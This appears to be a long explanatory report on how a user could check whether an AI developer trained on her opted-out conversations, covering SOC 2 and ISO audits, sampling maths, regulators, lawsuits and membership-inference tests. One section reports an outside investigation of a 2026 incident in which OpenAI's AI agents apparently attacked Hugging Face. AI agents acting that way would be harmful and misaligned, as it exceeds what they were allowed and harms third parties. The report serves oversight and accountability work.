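SOC 2 is a kind of audit report designed by the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants. The auditor examines a company's controls, routine safeguards such as requiring a manager to approve each new login. A Type 1 report assesses only how the controls are designed, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked throughout a chosen period. *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), an appendix to a witness's statement on the US Department of Labor's website, lists what a Type 2 report contains: the company's description of its system, a written statement by its management that the controls worked, and the auditor's opinion with the tests and their results.

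A company's management decides much of what the auditor examines. KPMG's *SOC2* (2025) explains that, before hiring the auditor, management chooses the services, the period and which of five categories to include: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Management also specifies the main promises to customers, and the auditor judges the controls against them. If an AI developer listed its promise not to train on opted-out conversations, the auditor would need to test the controls behind that promise, but if it listed only promises about encryption and reliable service, the auditor could ignore training.

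The auditor usually tests a sample. Openlane's *Audit Principles and Concepts* gives the example of a company that requires a signed form whenever an employee leaves. If 100 people left during the audit period, the auditor picks some of them and checks their forms. A filter that removes opted-out conversations doesn't produce signed forms, so the auditor might read its settings, watch it reject one test conversation and check 25 approvals for changes to its code. The filter could pass all these tests and still fail for accounts that had recently changed plan, because none of the tests involves looking in the training set.

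AICPA's *Trust Services Criteria* (2020) sets out the criteria an auditor uses to assess a company's controls. Under the privacy criteria, a company should use personal information only for its stated purposes and follow people's stated preferences, which would include an opt-out. But an unpublished lemma without its author's name may no longer count as personal information. The confidentiality criteria cover more kinds of material, but mainly concern identifying it, keeping it for the required period and then destroying it. The security criteria limit the movement of data to authorised people and processes. An audit against them might detect an engineer who copied chats without permission, but not an authorised export that included opted-out chats by mistake.

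The processing integrity criteria require records of what enters a system and what the system does with it, which is closer to what the mathematician needs. OpenAI's two latest SOC 2 reports don't cover this category. *What Certifications Anthropic Holds*, a guide by the consultancy Claude Implementation, lists processing integrity for Anthropic but not privacy. Even when a report covers processing integrity, the auditor might examine only how the service answers requests, because training is a separate process.

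Some auditors also do poor work. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports that an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve, a start-up that automates compliance work, of fabricating SOC 2 and ISO 27001 evidence and sending customers to audit firms that rubber-stamped reports. Those are allegations, but the AICPA had wider concerns and in May 2026 alerted peer reviewers to the risk of firms using identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests for different clients, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. Reviewers who see warning signs may now compare several of a firm's audits, often about five. But each firm needs a review only once every three years, according to the AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025). None of this reporting concerns OpenAI's or Anthropic's auditors.

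### Products and dates in scope

OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) lists eight business products, including ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT for Education, the API and Codex. It omits the personal ChatGPT plans, whose users depend most on the opt-out. Codex appears under a heading for enterprise products, so it is unclear whether the audits cover Codex sessions on a personal plan. Anthropic likewise presents its SOC 2, ISO 27001 and ISO 42001 credentials on a page about commercial products and refers personal-plan users to a separate page.

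SOC 2 reports are limited by date as well as by product. According to OpenAI's *Trust Portal*, the company's last two reports cover January to June 2025 and July 2025 to June 2026. OpenAI says it had been training the model behind its Navier–Stokes proof since 28 August 2026, so neither report covers that training. If the company keeps to a twelve-month cycle, the next period will end in June 2027. KPMG says auditors usually aim to issue a report 30 to 45 days after the period ends. Thom says he opted out on 29 June 2026, one day before the latest period ended.

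SOC 2 reports are also restricted to readers who know the system, such as customers, business partners and regulators. OpenAI gives its reports to customers who have an account on its portal. If a peer reviewer pastes a manuscript into ChatGPT, the author may have no way to read the report.

### ISO certificates

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes standards for management systems, which are how a company sets rules, assigns responsibility and corrects mistakes. ISO 27001 covers information security, ISO 27701 covers privacy and ISO 42001 covers AI. The company defines the system's scope and writes a Statement of Applicability, which lists the controls it uses and explains any it leaves out. An outside body then audits the system and issues a certificate, normally valid for three years, with a smaller audit each year.

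ISO 42001 comes closest to addressing the mathematician's concern because it includes a control on recording where an AI system's data came from. But an auditor could approve the record-keeping process without checking that the record for any particular training file was true. Anthropic has published its ISO 42001 certificate, while OpenAI's compliance table has no column for this standard.

| Credential | What the auditor assesses | What outsiders can read | When the auditor might notice opted-out chats in training |
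|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 2 | Whether chosen controls worked over a period | The full report, if they are eligible customers | The opt-out filter is a listed control and the sample includes a failure |
| ISO 27001 | Management of information security | The certificate and its scope | The company treats training exports as a security risk and the auditor examines one |
| ISO 27701 | Management of personal information | The certificate and its scope | The auditor follows a user's choice as far as the training set |
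| ISO 42001 | Management of AI systems | The certificate and its scope | The auditor checks the recorded source of an affected training file |

### An audit aimed at training use

To find out whether opted-out conversations had entered training, an auditor would first need a dated list of every account that opted out. The developer should not produce this list from the database that its training filter uses. If a fault in that database had erased the mathematician's opt-out, her account would be missing from the list and the auditor would never examine it. The auditor should build the list from other records, such as logs of clicks on the setting, and invite some users to send their own evidence of opting out.

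She also needs data lineage, a record of each step from the stored conversation to the training batch. For lemma 4, it would show which export included the conversation, which version of the filter processed it, and which exercises a model wrote from it. De-identification normally breaks this record. The developer could preserve it by assigning each conversation a random code before removing the name, and giving only the auditor the table that matches codes to accounts. Without such a code, the auditor would have to search for distinctive phrases.

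Access logs help auditors find routes that the lineage records omit, such as a researcher who reads failed sessions and writes new training tasks about them. In interviews, an engineer might also mention a folder that somebody copied by hand to meet a deadline, or a second training pipeline missing from the company's diagram. The auditor should question the people who run the filter separately from the people who build the training sets and compare their answers.

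The developer has to agree to publication of the audit report before anyone knows the result. If it can suppress bad reports, customers will see only good ones and learn little from them. The agreement should let the developer remove personal details and trade secrets, but the auditor should be free to state whether the removals affected her conclusions. An ordinary audit clause in a customer's contract may not allow publication, since the customer often has to keep the findings confidential.

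The audit also has to begin before the evidence disappears, because routine deletion and zero data retention can leave no stored conversations to start from. The auditor could open test accounts, opt out of training and submit invented proofs during the year, then look for those proofs in the training files. The developer must not know which accounts are the auditor's.

### How many conversations to trace

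Suppose that a fraction p of the excluded conversations leaked into training. If the auditor picks n conversations at random and traces each one correctly, her chance of finding at least one leak is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If 0.1% of the excluded conversations leaked, an auditor who traces 25 of them has about a 2.5% chance of finding a leak, while one who traces 3,000 has about a 95% chance. Finding no leaks in 3,000 traces is therefore good evidence that the rate is below 0.1%. But if the company holds ten million excluded conversations, a rate just under 0.1% still means almost 10,000 leaks. To rule out a rate of 0.01% with the same confidence, the auditor needs about 30,000 traces.

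Her searches will sometimes miss a leaked conversation, especially if a model rewrote it. If she recognises only half of the leaked conversations, she has to replace p with p/2 and needs about 6,000 traces instead of 3,000. A larger sample won't help with leaks that her searches never recognise, such as synthetic text with no lineage record.

Leaks caused by software faults are also likely to cluster. Suppose that every leak came from accounts that had recently changed plan, and that these accounts hold 1% of the excluded conversations. An overall leak rate of 0.1% would mean a rate of 10% in this group, and an auditor who traced 30 of the group's conversations would have about a 96% chance of finding a leak. The complaints on Hacker News about settings that switched themselves back on would give an auditor a sensible place to look first, even if most of the users had misremembered.

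A random sample is a poor way to settle an individual complaint. If the mathematician has 200 sessions among the ten million, and only hers leaked, an auditor who traced 3,000 sessions at random would have about a 6% chance of finding one of them. The auditor should instead trace all of her sessions, or all of Thom's. That is a much smaller job than the general audit, and the developer could offer it to anyone with a serious complaint.

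### What outside reviewers could see at OpenAI

In July and August 2026, three outside researchers examined OpenAI's internal records about a different matter, a July security incident involving its AI agents and the AI company Hugging Face. Two worked for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third came from the research group Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of their access in detail, so it is useful evidence of what a developer will allow.

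OpenAI set the dates under review, 26 June to 13 July, and both sides agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its own investigation and its planned remedies. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, except a general description of the scope and terms. The reviewers could say whether OpenAI had removed anything important without an agreed explanation.

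The reviewers planned to spend two days at OpenAI, from 29 to 31 July, and worked from about 285 transcripts that the company had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they raised questions and noted gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice, but it supplied a broader set of 1,196 transcripts only for the third visit, on 15 and 16 August. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts, so a report written after the first visit would have drawn on less than a quarter of them. Wijk and colleagues say they significantly expanded and revised their report as a result.

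The reviewers could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said was also unavailable to its own researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems directly, so they had to ask for datasets, and the company's staff chose how to retrieve them. The reviewers spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and relied on the company's assurance that the transcripts were unredacted, although they noticed no sign that this was false. The three reviewers had far too much text to read themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents running on an OpenAI model. The agents made errors that the reviewers did not catch for some time.

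The reviewers tested whether the data were complete by tracing a random sample of 100 messages back to the transcripts. They concluded that the transcripts came from the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. An auditor could trace opted-out conversations in much the same way, but would need a larger sample to detect rare failures. Even if all 100 traces had succeeded, the reviewers could have ruled out only gaps larger than about 3%, at 95% confidence.

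Wijk and colleagues stand by their answers to the seven questions, but say they are less confident than they would be about a simpler incident that people could investigate by hand. They took no payment from OpenAI, but used roughly $400,000 in free computing credits from the company. They also acknowledge that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that they worried their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future. They say this affected some of their judgements during drafting and redaction. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reported that METR nevertheless called the exercise an "excellent precedent".

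One commenter on the LessWrong forum's version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* argued that the method would "fail catastrophically" in a truly serious case. Another agreed that the limits were surprising, but pointed out that OpenAI had let the reviewers return twice when the first data was not enough. Both points are fair, since OpenAI cooperated more than the original terms required, but the reviewers had no legal power of inspection and depended on that cooperation.

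The same terms would work badly for the mathematicians. If OpenAI limited the review to the two months covered by its denial of 9 September, the reviewers could not examine Buckmaster's earlier sessions. They also could not show that no other training file existed if staff selected the files. METR had proposed broader access shortly before the review began. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models and analyse training data, and independent researchers to lead or review the investigations.

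### Proposals for independent auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes regular outside audits of the leading AI developers, with four levels of assurance. Level 1 matches the best current practice. At level 2, the near-term goal for the most advanced companies, auditors receive more internal information and rely less on the company's statements. Only at level 4 could auditors rule out significant deception by the company, and the paper says that levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. A careful data-use audit would fit level 2 if the developer was honest and mainly worried about software faults. Catching a developer that deliberately hid a training set would require an audit closer to level 4.

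The proposal's security category includes the theft of user data from a developer, but not the developer's own use of a customer's draft for training. Auditors would need to include data-use commitments explicitly among the claims they verify. The paper's plan for continuous monitoring would help, because an audit conclusion would lapse when the facts behind it changed. For example, if a developer replaced its opt-out filter in March, the audit conclusion about the old filter would lapse then, rather than standing until the following year.

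Auditors have difficulty staying independent because the company under audit normally pays them and can hire a more lenient auditor next time. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms to prevent this, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies. They also want a body that inspects auditors and can withdraw their accreditation, like the one that oversees auditors of American public companies. Brundage, a former policy chief at OpenAI, leads AVERI, a non-profit institute that promotes such audits. It had raised $7.5 million, partly from employees of leading AI companies, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. These donations are the kind of financial tie that Brundage and colleagues think auditors should disclose, although they don't give the employees' companies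 control.

The AICPA is piloting an assurance certification for AI systems with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, and the Journal of Accountancy expects a full launch in early 2027. In Europe, a code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers of the riskiest models to give external evaluators free access to those models, but access to test a model does not include access to the conversations used to train it. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) notes that some readers take the EU's rules to imply a need for independent auditors.

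An auditor who searches training files may see thousands of other people's conversations. Brundage and colleagues suggest using AI tools to analyse material that is too sensitive to share directly. Researchers have also proposed running audits in a trusted execution environment, a processor mode that isolates a computation from the machine's operator. The developer would load its training files, and the auditor would load an encrypted list of the conversations she wanted to trace. The processor would release only the number of matches, so she would not see other users' chats and the developer would not learn whose conversations she was tracing. She could use remote attestation, a signed report from the hardware, to check which search program had run. She would still not know whether the developer had loaded every training file, which cryptographic training records are meant to show.

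## What regulators and courts can force into the open

The outside researchers who examined OpenAI's records in the summer of 2026 saw only what the company agreed to show them. Regulators and courts can demand records that a developer would rather keep private, but each needs a legal reason to act. A complaint about an unpublished lemma fits none of those reasons very well, because privacy regulators protect personal information, consumer regulators pursue misleading promises, and courts hear claims that somebody has brought and paid for.

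### The Canadian investigation of OpenAI

Much of what is publicly known about training on ChatGPT conversations comes from a joint Canadian investigation that began with one person's complaint. In April 2023 the federal privacy commissioner began investigating an allegation that OpenAI had used the complainant's personal information without consent. A month later the commissioner closed that case and opened a wider inquiry with the regulators of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta. Their staff questioned OpenAI employees in San Francisco, in Gatineau and online, and tested ChatGPT in a laboratory from November 2023 to May 2024. The four offices published their findings on 6 May 2026.

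The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its partners obtained a dated history of ChatGPT's training opt-out by questioning OpenAI. When ChatGPT launched in November 2022, users who did not want OpenAI to train on their chats had to contact its support service. OpenAI added a web form in February 2023 and a setting in April, but for the next year anyone who used the setting also lost their chat history. The regulators called this a "deceptive design pattern". OpenAI told them that only a negligible number of Canadian users had opted out by October 2023. It also confirmed to them, as it would have been unlikely to do for a single user, that the opt-out had for a time been missing for people who used ChatGPT in a phone's browser without an account. OpenAI fixed that fault on 4 November 2025.

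All four offices accepted that training on a small share of users' chats was a proportionate way to improve the models, but they disagreed about consent. The federal, British Columbia and Alberta offices found that OpenAI should have obtained express consent, because chats could contain sensitive information and few users at the time expected a company to train on them. OpenAI warned users not to share sensitive information, but people without an account saw the warning only after they sent their first prompt.

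Quebec's regulator thought the notice to account holders was good enough, but found that OpenAI had broken a different rule. Since 22 September 2023, Quebec law has required companies to set privacy controls to their most protective level by default, and OpenAI had left training switched on. The company argued that the rule concerned confidentiality, meaning disclosure to outsiders, and so did not apply to its internal use of chats. The regulator replied that the rule also covers collection and use. That reading would help the mathematician, since she worries about what the developer itself does with her draft.

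OpenAI refused to let the investigators examine its systems, citing security, confidentiality and operational concerns. Canadian law lets the federal commissioner compel evidence and enter business premises, but those powers are hard to use against a company based in San Francisco. The regulators therefore could not measure how well OpenAI had removed personal details from its training data, or confirm its claim that licensed material made up less than 1% of the pre-training data. When the federal office later accepted that a new filter would reduce the risk, it relied on OpenAI's own evaluations. The findings are good evidence about whether the practices OpenAI described were lawful, but much weaker evidence that its software followed those practices.

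A user can learn little by asking OpenAI what its training data contains. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), OpenAI gives people access to information in its training data only when it can verify that the information relates directly and uniquely to them. Otherwise it tells them only whether their name appears in the datasets. The mathematician could not learn from that answer whether lemma 4 is in the data. The answer will probably be yes if she has a public web page, and it may be no if she has no public profile and a filter removed her name from her chats.

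OpenAI disagreed with most of the findings but made several commitments:

- Within three months, it would warn people without accounts, before their first prompt, that it may review their chats and train on them. It would also explain its sources of training data more fully.
- Within six months, it would make data exports easier to read and tell users how to challenge an incomplete one.
- It would send the regulators quarterly reports, with supporting evidence, until it had met every commitment.

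OpenAI keeps some old training sets as a historical benchmark after it stops training on them, and it also agreed to report on the controls that prevent their reuse. A privacy regulator has reason to want these datasets deleted, but an investigator who needs to know what an older model learned would want OpenAI to keep them. None of the commitments would let a user find out whether a particular conversation was used in training.

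The federal office declared the case "conditionally resolved" because of these promises. British Columbia and Alberta considered the consent problem unresolved because OpenAI had not obtained, and could not obtain, consent for the personal information it took from the web. Quebec left both consent and retention unresolved. These findings all concern GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI retired in July 2024 and April 2025, so they are not evidence either way about the models in the mathematicians' disputes.

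### What the EU and California make developers publish

Some laws require every developer to disclose basic facts about training, even if no one has complained. Under the EU's AI Act, companies that offer general-purpose models must publish a summary of the content they trained on. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) covers every stage from pre-training to fine-tuning, but requires only "minimal information" about user data. A developer must state whether it trained on people's interactions with its models or its other products, and describe those products in general terms. It doesn't have to give the exact mix of sources. For synthetic data, it mainly has to identify the models that produced the text, so exercises based on a lemma in an unpublished draft would appear under the name of the model that wrote them.

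A truthful entry on user data might read, "Yes, text conversations from our consumer chatbot and coding agent." The mathematician could already learn roughly that from the developer's help pages. But a false or missing entry can lead to a fine of up to 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce the rule since 2 August 2026, although models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The office can check that a developer has completed the form properly and demand corrections, but it does not check whether the developer used a particular work.

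Developers were slow to comply before enforcement began. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found five summaries published by 12 January 2026, none of them from a major developer. The paper also provides a checklist of 242 measures for judging the summaries. Only 14 concern user data, because the form asks for little about it.

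California's training-data transparency law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers to post a high-level summary of the datasets behind any generative AI system they offer to Californians. The summary must describe the sources and the rough number of data points, and state whether the data include personal information and whether the developer used synthetic data. It must also say when the developer collected the data and first used them. If a developer stated that it had collected its only set of user conversations between January and June, the mathematician could conclude that a draft she first typed in August was not in that set. But the law allows a developer to state that collection is continuing, which would leave her with no end date. The law also has no penalties of its own, so enforcement would probably depend on California's general law against unfair competition.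 In December 2025 xAI sued to block the law, arguing that it would force the company to give up trade secrets.

Both laws apply to models that a company offers to others. OpenAI used an internal model for its Navier–Stokes proof, so neither law clearly requires a summary for that model unless the company releases it.

### Asking for one's own records

Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people ask a company whether it is processing their personal data, for what purposes, and who has received the data. They can also obtain a copy. The company normally has a month to answer and can take two more months if the request is complex.

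"Personal data" is a broad term. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that a candidate's written exam answers were his personal data, partly because they reflected his knowledge and reasoning. A draft proof stored under the mathematician's account would probably qualify for the same reason.

A later ruling, *Pankki S* (2023), concerned access logs. An employee of a Finnish bank who was also its customer wanted to know which colleagues had looked at his customer data. The court held that he was entitled to the dates and purposes of those searches, but not normally to the names of staff who had acted on the bank's instructions. Thom works in Dresden, so he could ask OpenAI when and why anyone had opened his conversations. The answer would still come from OpenAI, but if it was incomplete, he could complain to a data protection authority, which can demand the underlying records.

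The right of access is weaker for training. If OpenAI had used his chats to improve its models, it would have to disclose that, but the chats might no longer be traceable to him. Article 11 excuses a company from most access requests when it cannot identify the person in the data, unless that person supplies information that makes identification possible. The mathematician could supply distinctive passages from her draft and ask the developer to search for them. But if a court held that the lemma stopped being personal data once her name was removed, the right would not cover it.

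| Source of information | What one user can learn | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| EU training summary | Whether the developer trained a model on users' interactions, and with which products | Whether her conversations were included |
| California's AB 2013 | A general description of the datasets, with dates | Whether her conversations were included |
| Canadian access request, as OpenAI handled it | Her account data, and whether her name appears in training data | Whether the lemma appears without her name |
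| GDPR access request | Her stored chats, how the company used them, and when and why staff opened them | Whether de-identified text from her draft entered training |

### Broken promises and deleted models

The United States has no general privacy law of this kind, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive, and it considers the overall impression as well as the literal words. A developer that trained on the mathematician's draft and then told her "We did not look at your data" could be deceiving her if she reasonably took the sentence to cover training.

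In January 2024, FTC staff warned in the post *AI Companies: Uphold Your Privacy and Confidentiality Commitments* that an AI company could break the law by training on customers' data after promising not to, and that the agency could make the company delete the resulting models.

The FTC had already done this to Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app. Everalbum told users that it would not apply face recognition to their pictures unless they switched it on, and that it would delete the pictures of people who closed their accounts. According to the FTC, most users could not turn face recognition off, and the company kept pictures from closed accounts and used photos from the app to develop face-recognition software. The 2021 settlement required Everalbum to delete the pictures it should not have kept and the models and algorithms it had built with users' photos.

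The FTC imposed similar terms on the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica in 2019 and, in 2022, on WW (formerly Weight Watchers), whose app had collected children's data. In 2023, it alleged that employees and contractors of Ring, which makes doorbell cameras, could watch customers' private videos and that Ring had used videos to train algorithms without consent. Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million and to delete models derived from videos it had reviewed unlawfully.

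An order worded like Everalbum's would hurt a leading AI developer far more, since one improperly used set of conversations might have contributed to several of its main models. That gives developers a reason to record where their training data came from. A company that can show the conversations were used in only one model has a good argument for keeping the others. But to get such an order, the FTC first needs evidence that the company broke its promise.

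The FTC can compel companies to produce evidence with a civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that each demand ran to 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. On 26 October the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. State officials have similar powers. Several states subpoenaed OpenAI in June over the safety of ChatGPT's users, according to Condon (2026) in *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*.

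None of this reporting connects the investigations to the mathematicians' drafts. The request for privacy policies would let the FTC compare OpenAI's promises with its internal records, but the agency generally keeps what it collects confidential, so users may learn nothing unless it brings a case.

The FTC can also order companies to supply information for a study that has no specific law enforcement purpose. It has used this power to ask OpenAI and six other companies about chatbots' effects on children. The FTC could do a similar study of how user conversations end up in training sets and publish a comparison of the main developers without accusing any of them.

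### Discovery in the New York Times case

A private lawsuit can expose more of a developer's files, because in American courts each side can obtain relevant evidence from the other before trial, a process called discovery. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for copying its articles to train their models. The case concerns published journalism, not private prompts, but it shows what a determined opponent can obtain through discovery.

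The newspaper's lawyers and experts searched OpenAI's training data under a protective order, which restricts who may see the material and what they may do with it. They worked on two virtual machines that OpenAI provided. In November 2024 the lawyers told the court that they and the experts had spent more than 150 hours searching when OpenAI engineers erased their work on one machine. OpenAI recovered much of it, but without the original folder structure and file names, so the lawyers could no longer use it to show where copied articles had gone into the models. The lawyers said they had no reason to think the deletion was intentional. OpenAI blamed a configuration change that the lawyers had requested.

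An investigator would need something close to this in the mathematicians' disputes, although a reworded lemma is harder to search for than a published article.

The lawsuit also affected ChatGPT users who had no part in it. A magistrate judge issued the order to retain chats in May 2025 because the plaintiffs wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced their journalism. The two sides then argued over a sample of 20 million consumer conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the relevant chats. The plaintiffs wanted all 20 million, partly because ordinary chats would help them test OpenAI's defence that its use of the articles was fair. In November 2025 the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce the whole de-identified sample, and the district judge upheld her decision in January 2026.

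OpenAI objected that more than 99.99% of the chats had nothing to do with the case. The judges thought that the small size of the sample, the removal of identifying details and the protective order gave users enough protection. The sample came from tens of billions of logs. If there were 40 billion, each chat had a 1 in 2,000 chance of selection, and a user with 200 chats had a chance of

1 − (1 − 1/2,000)²⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

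that at least one of hers was in the sample. The protective order bars the lawyers from using any mathematics they find there for other purposes, but they would still be more people who could read her draft.

OpenAI had a commercial interest in handing over less, but its privacy objection was reasonable. If it had selected the relevant chats itself, though, the plaintiffs would have had to trust its search. A mathematician who demanded to search OpenAI's training conversations would create the same conflict, because the complete set would contain other researchers' drafts. A court could reduce the exposure by appointing a neutral expert to run the search and report only the matches.

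To get that far, she would first need a federal complaint containing facts that make misuse plausible. It might not be enough that OpenAI had her draft and later proved a related theorem. OpenAI's consumer terms have also sent most American users' disputes to private arbitration, which usually allows less discovery and produces fewer public records. Even in court, a judge would weigh the cost of a search against what was at stake.

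### Privilege and material typed into a chatbot

In February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff ruled in *United States v. Heppner* that prosecutors could read about 31 documents that Heppner, an executive facing fraud charges, had prepared with Claude. The documents covered his possible defence, and he later gave them to his lawyers. Attorney–client privilege did not apply because it protects confidential communications between clients and their lawyers, and Claude is not a lawyer. Rakoff also found that Heppner could not reasonably expect confidentiality, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to collect prompts and outputs, train on them and disclose them to outsiders, including the authorities. The work-product doctrine, which protects material prepared for litigation, did not help Heppner because his lawyers had not asked him to do the work.

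In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a Michigan magistrate judge reached a different result for a woman representing herself in an employment case. He refused her former employer's request for records of her ChatGPT use because he considered them work product. People normally lose that protection by giving material to an opponent or making it likely that an opponent will get it. The judge saw ChatGPT as a tool, not a person, so he did not think she had disclosed anything to anyone by using it.

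The rulings are compatible because privilege depends more on confidentiality than work-product protection does. Neither ruling binds other courts. A lawyer who uses a business account with strict confidentiality terms would have a better argument than Heppner did, particularly if the work was part of giving legal advice.

### Trade secrets and unpublished theorems

A similar argument about confidentiality arises in trade-secret law. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act covers scientific and technical information as well as business plans. The owner must have taken reasonable steps to keep the information secret, and the information must have economic value because others don't know it. Telling a secret to someone with no duty to protect it usually ends the protection. A developer could therefore argue that a user gave her secret away by entering it into a consumer service whose policy allows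 training and human review.

She could reply that companies keep secrets in cloud storage and email, and that a provider's limited access does not make those secrets generally known. Her argument would be stronger if she had opted out of training, and stronger still if she had a contract with a confidentiality clause.

The mathematician would find it harder to show economic value than a drug company with a secret molecule would, because a theorem about fluids may have no buyer. The Clay prize doesn't establish that value, because mathematicians earn it by publishing a proof, while trade-secret law protects the value that comes from secrecy. She could argue that secrecy is valuable until she publishes, since a rival who learned her method could publish first. She would still have to prove that the developer took the method from her, because the Act allows anyone to use a secret they worked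 out independently.

Other kinds of intellectual property help even less. Copyright protects the wording of her unpublished draft as soon as she writes it down, but American law expressly excludes ideas, methods and discoveries. A developer might infringe her copyright by reproducing three pages, but would not by proving the same theorem in its own words. Patents can cover some practical applications of mathematics, but not a formula or theorem as such.

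A contract can protect an idea that no property right covers. If the developer promised not to train on her draft and trained on it anyway, she could sue for breach without showing that lemma 4 was a trade secret. But contract damages mainly compensate for financial loss, and a court would struggle to put a monetary value on the harm of publishing second.

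## Testing a model from outside for traces of private text

Before the mathematician can sue, she needs some evidence that the developer used her draft, and the finished model may be the only evidence she can examine herself. Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a given text was in a model's training data. It works because a model usually gives slightly higher probability to text it has trained on. For a single document, the difference is normally too small to support an accusation.

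### From probabilities to a test

The tester runs the text through the model and reads off the probability that the model gave to each token, given the tokens before it. For a text x of T tokens, the loss is the average error per token:

L(x) = −(1/T) Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Suppose a model assigns the four tokens of a short phrase probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1, which gives a loss of 1.15. If training on the phrase raises the second probability to 0.3 and the last to 0.2, the loss falls to 0.93. The simplest test sets a threshold and counts every text with a loss below it as part of the training data.

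Using loss alone to detect whether a model trained on a text works badly because some texts have a low loss in any model. "Let ε > 0 be given" is predictable to a model that has trained on other mathematics papers, while an original argument full of typing errors may have a high loss even after the model has trained on it. Some tests try to correct for this by averaging the loss over only the least predictable tokens, or by comparing the loss with how far an ordinary compression program can shrink the text.

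A better correction uses a reference model, which resembles the suspect model but has not trained on the text. If both models give the draft a low loss, the draft is simply predictable. If only the suspect model does, training is a possible explanation. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, developed this into the likelihood-ratio attack. (Privacy researchers call these tests attacks because an intruder could use one to learn whether somebody's record was in a sensitive dataset.) In its full form, the tester trains many reference models, some with the text and some without it, and compares two probabilities:

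Λ = p(loss | trained on x) / p(loss | not trained on x)

Suppose the draft's loss averages 2.45 in models that trained on it and 2.50 in models that did not, and follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05 in both groups. If the suspect model's loss on the draft is 2.44, Λ is about 2, meaning that this loss is about twice as likely if the model trained on the draft. This is weak evidence because the two curves overlap so much.

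Two rates describe how good a test is. If a tester tries 1,000 documents that were in the training data and 1,000 that were not, and flags 38 of the first group and 10 of the second, the true positive rate is 3.8% and the false positive rate is 1%. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes the test's performance across all thresholds for flagging a document. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen training document scores higher than a randomly chosen document from outside the training data, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

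A test can reach an AUROC of 0.75 by ranking most training documents slightly higher than other documents, without clearly separating any of them. Carlini and colleagues therefore argued that researchers should report the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1%. This is also the right standard for a test used to accuse a developer.

### What the strongest tests achieve

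Few researchers can afford to train even one large reference model. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 reference models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters and used 128 in most tests. When the suspect model was trained with one pass over about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently, the AUROC stayed below 0.7. It was 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 for the largest. Other conditions made the test more successful. For a model with 140 million parameters, one pass over a smaller dataset gave an AUROC of 0.753, and ten passes over the standard amount of text raised the AUROC from 0.573 to 0.797.

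Hayes and colleagues also looked at the 1,000 texts that their test ranked as most likely to be training data. Of these, 713 were, so a tester who relied on the whole list would have wrongly accused the developer over 287 texts. Many verdicts depended on chance details, such as the order in which the model had processed its data. A correct verdict also didn't mean that the model would reproduce the text. Even for the easiest of the 713 to extract, a tester would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of getting the model to produce the next 50 tokens.

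The clearest measurement of a single document's effect on a model comes from a randomised experiment. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated the 50-billion-token middle stage of training for OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They prepared 7,814 pairs of documents matched for type, length and difficulty, and added one randomly chosen document from each pair to the training data. The institute's own model was a near-perfect reference because it was trained on the same data in the same order, without the added documents.

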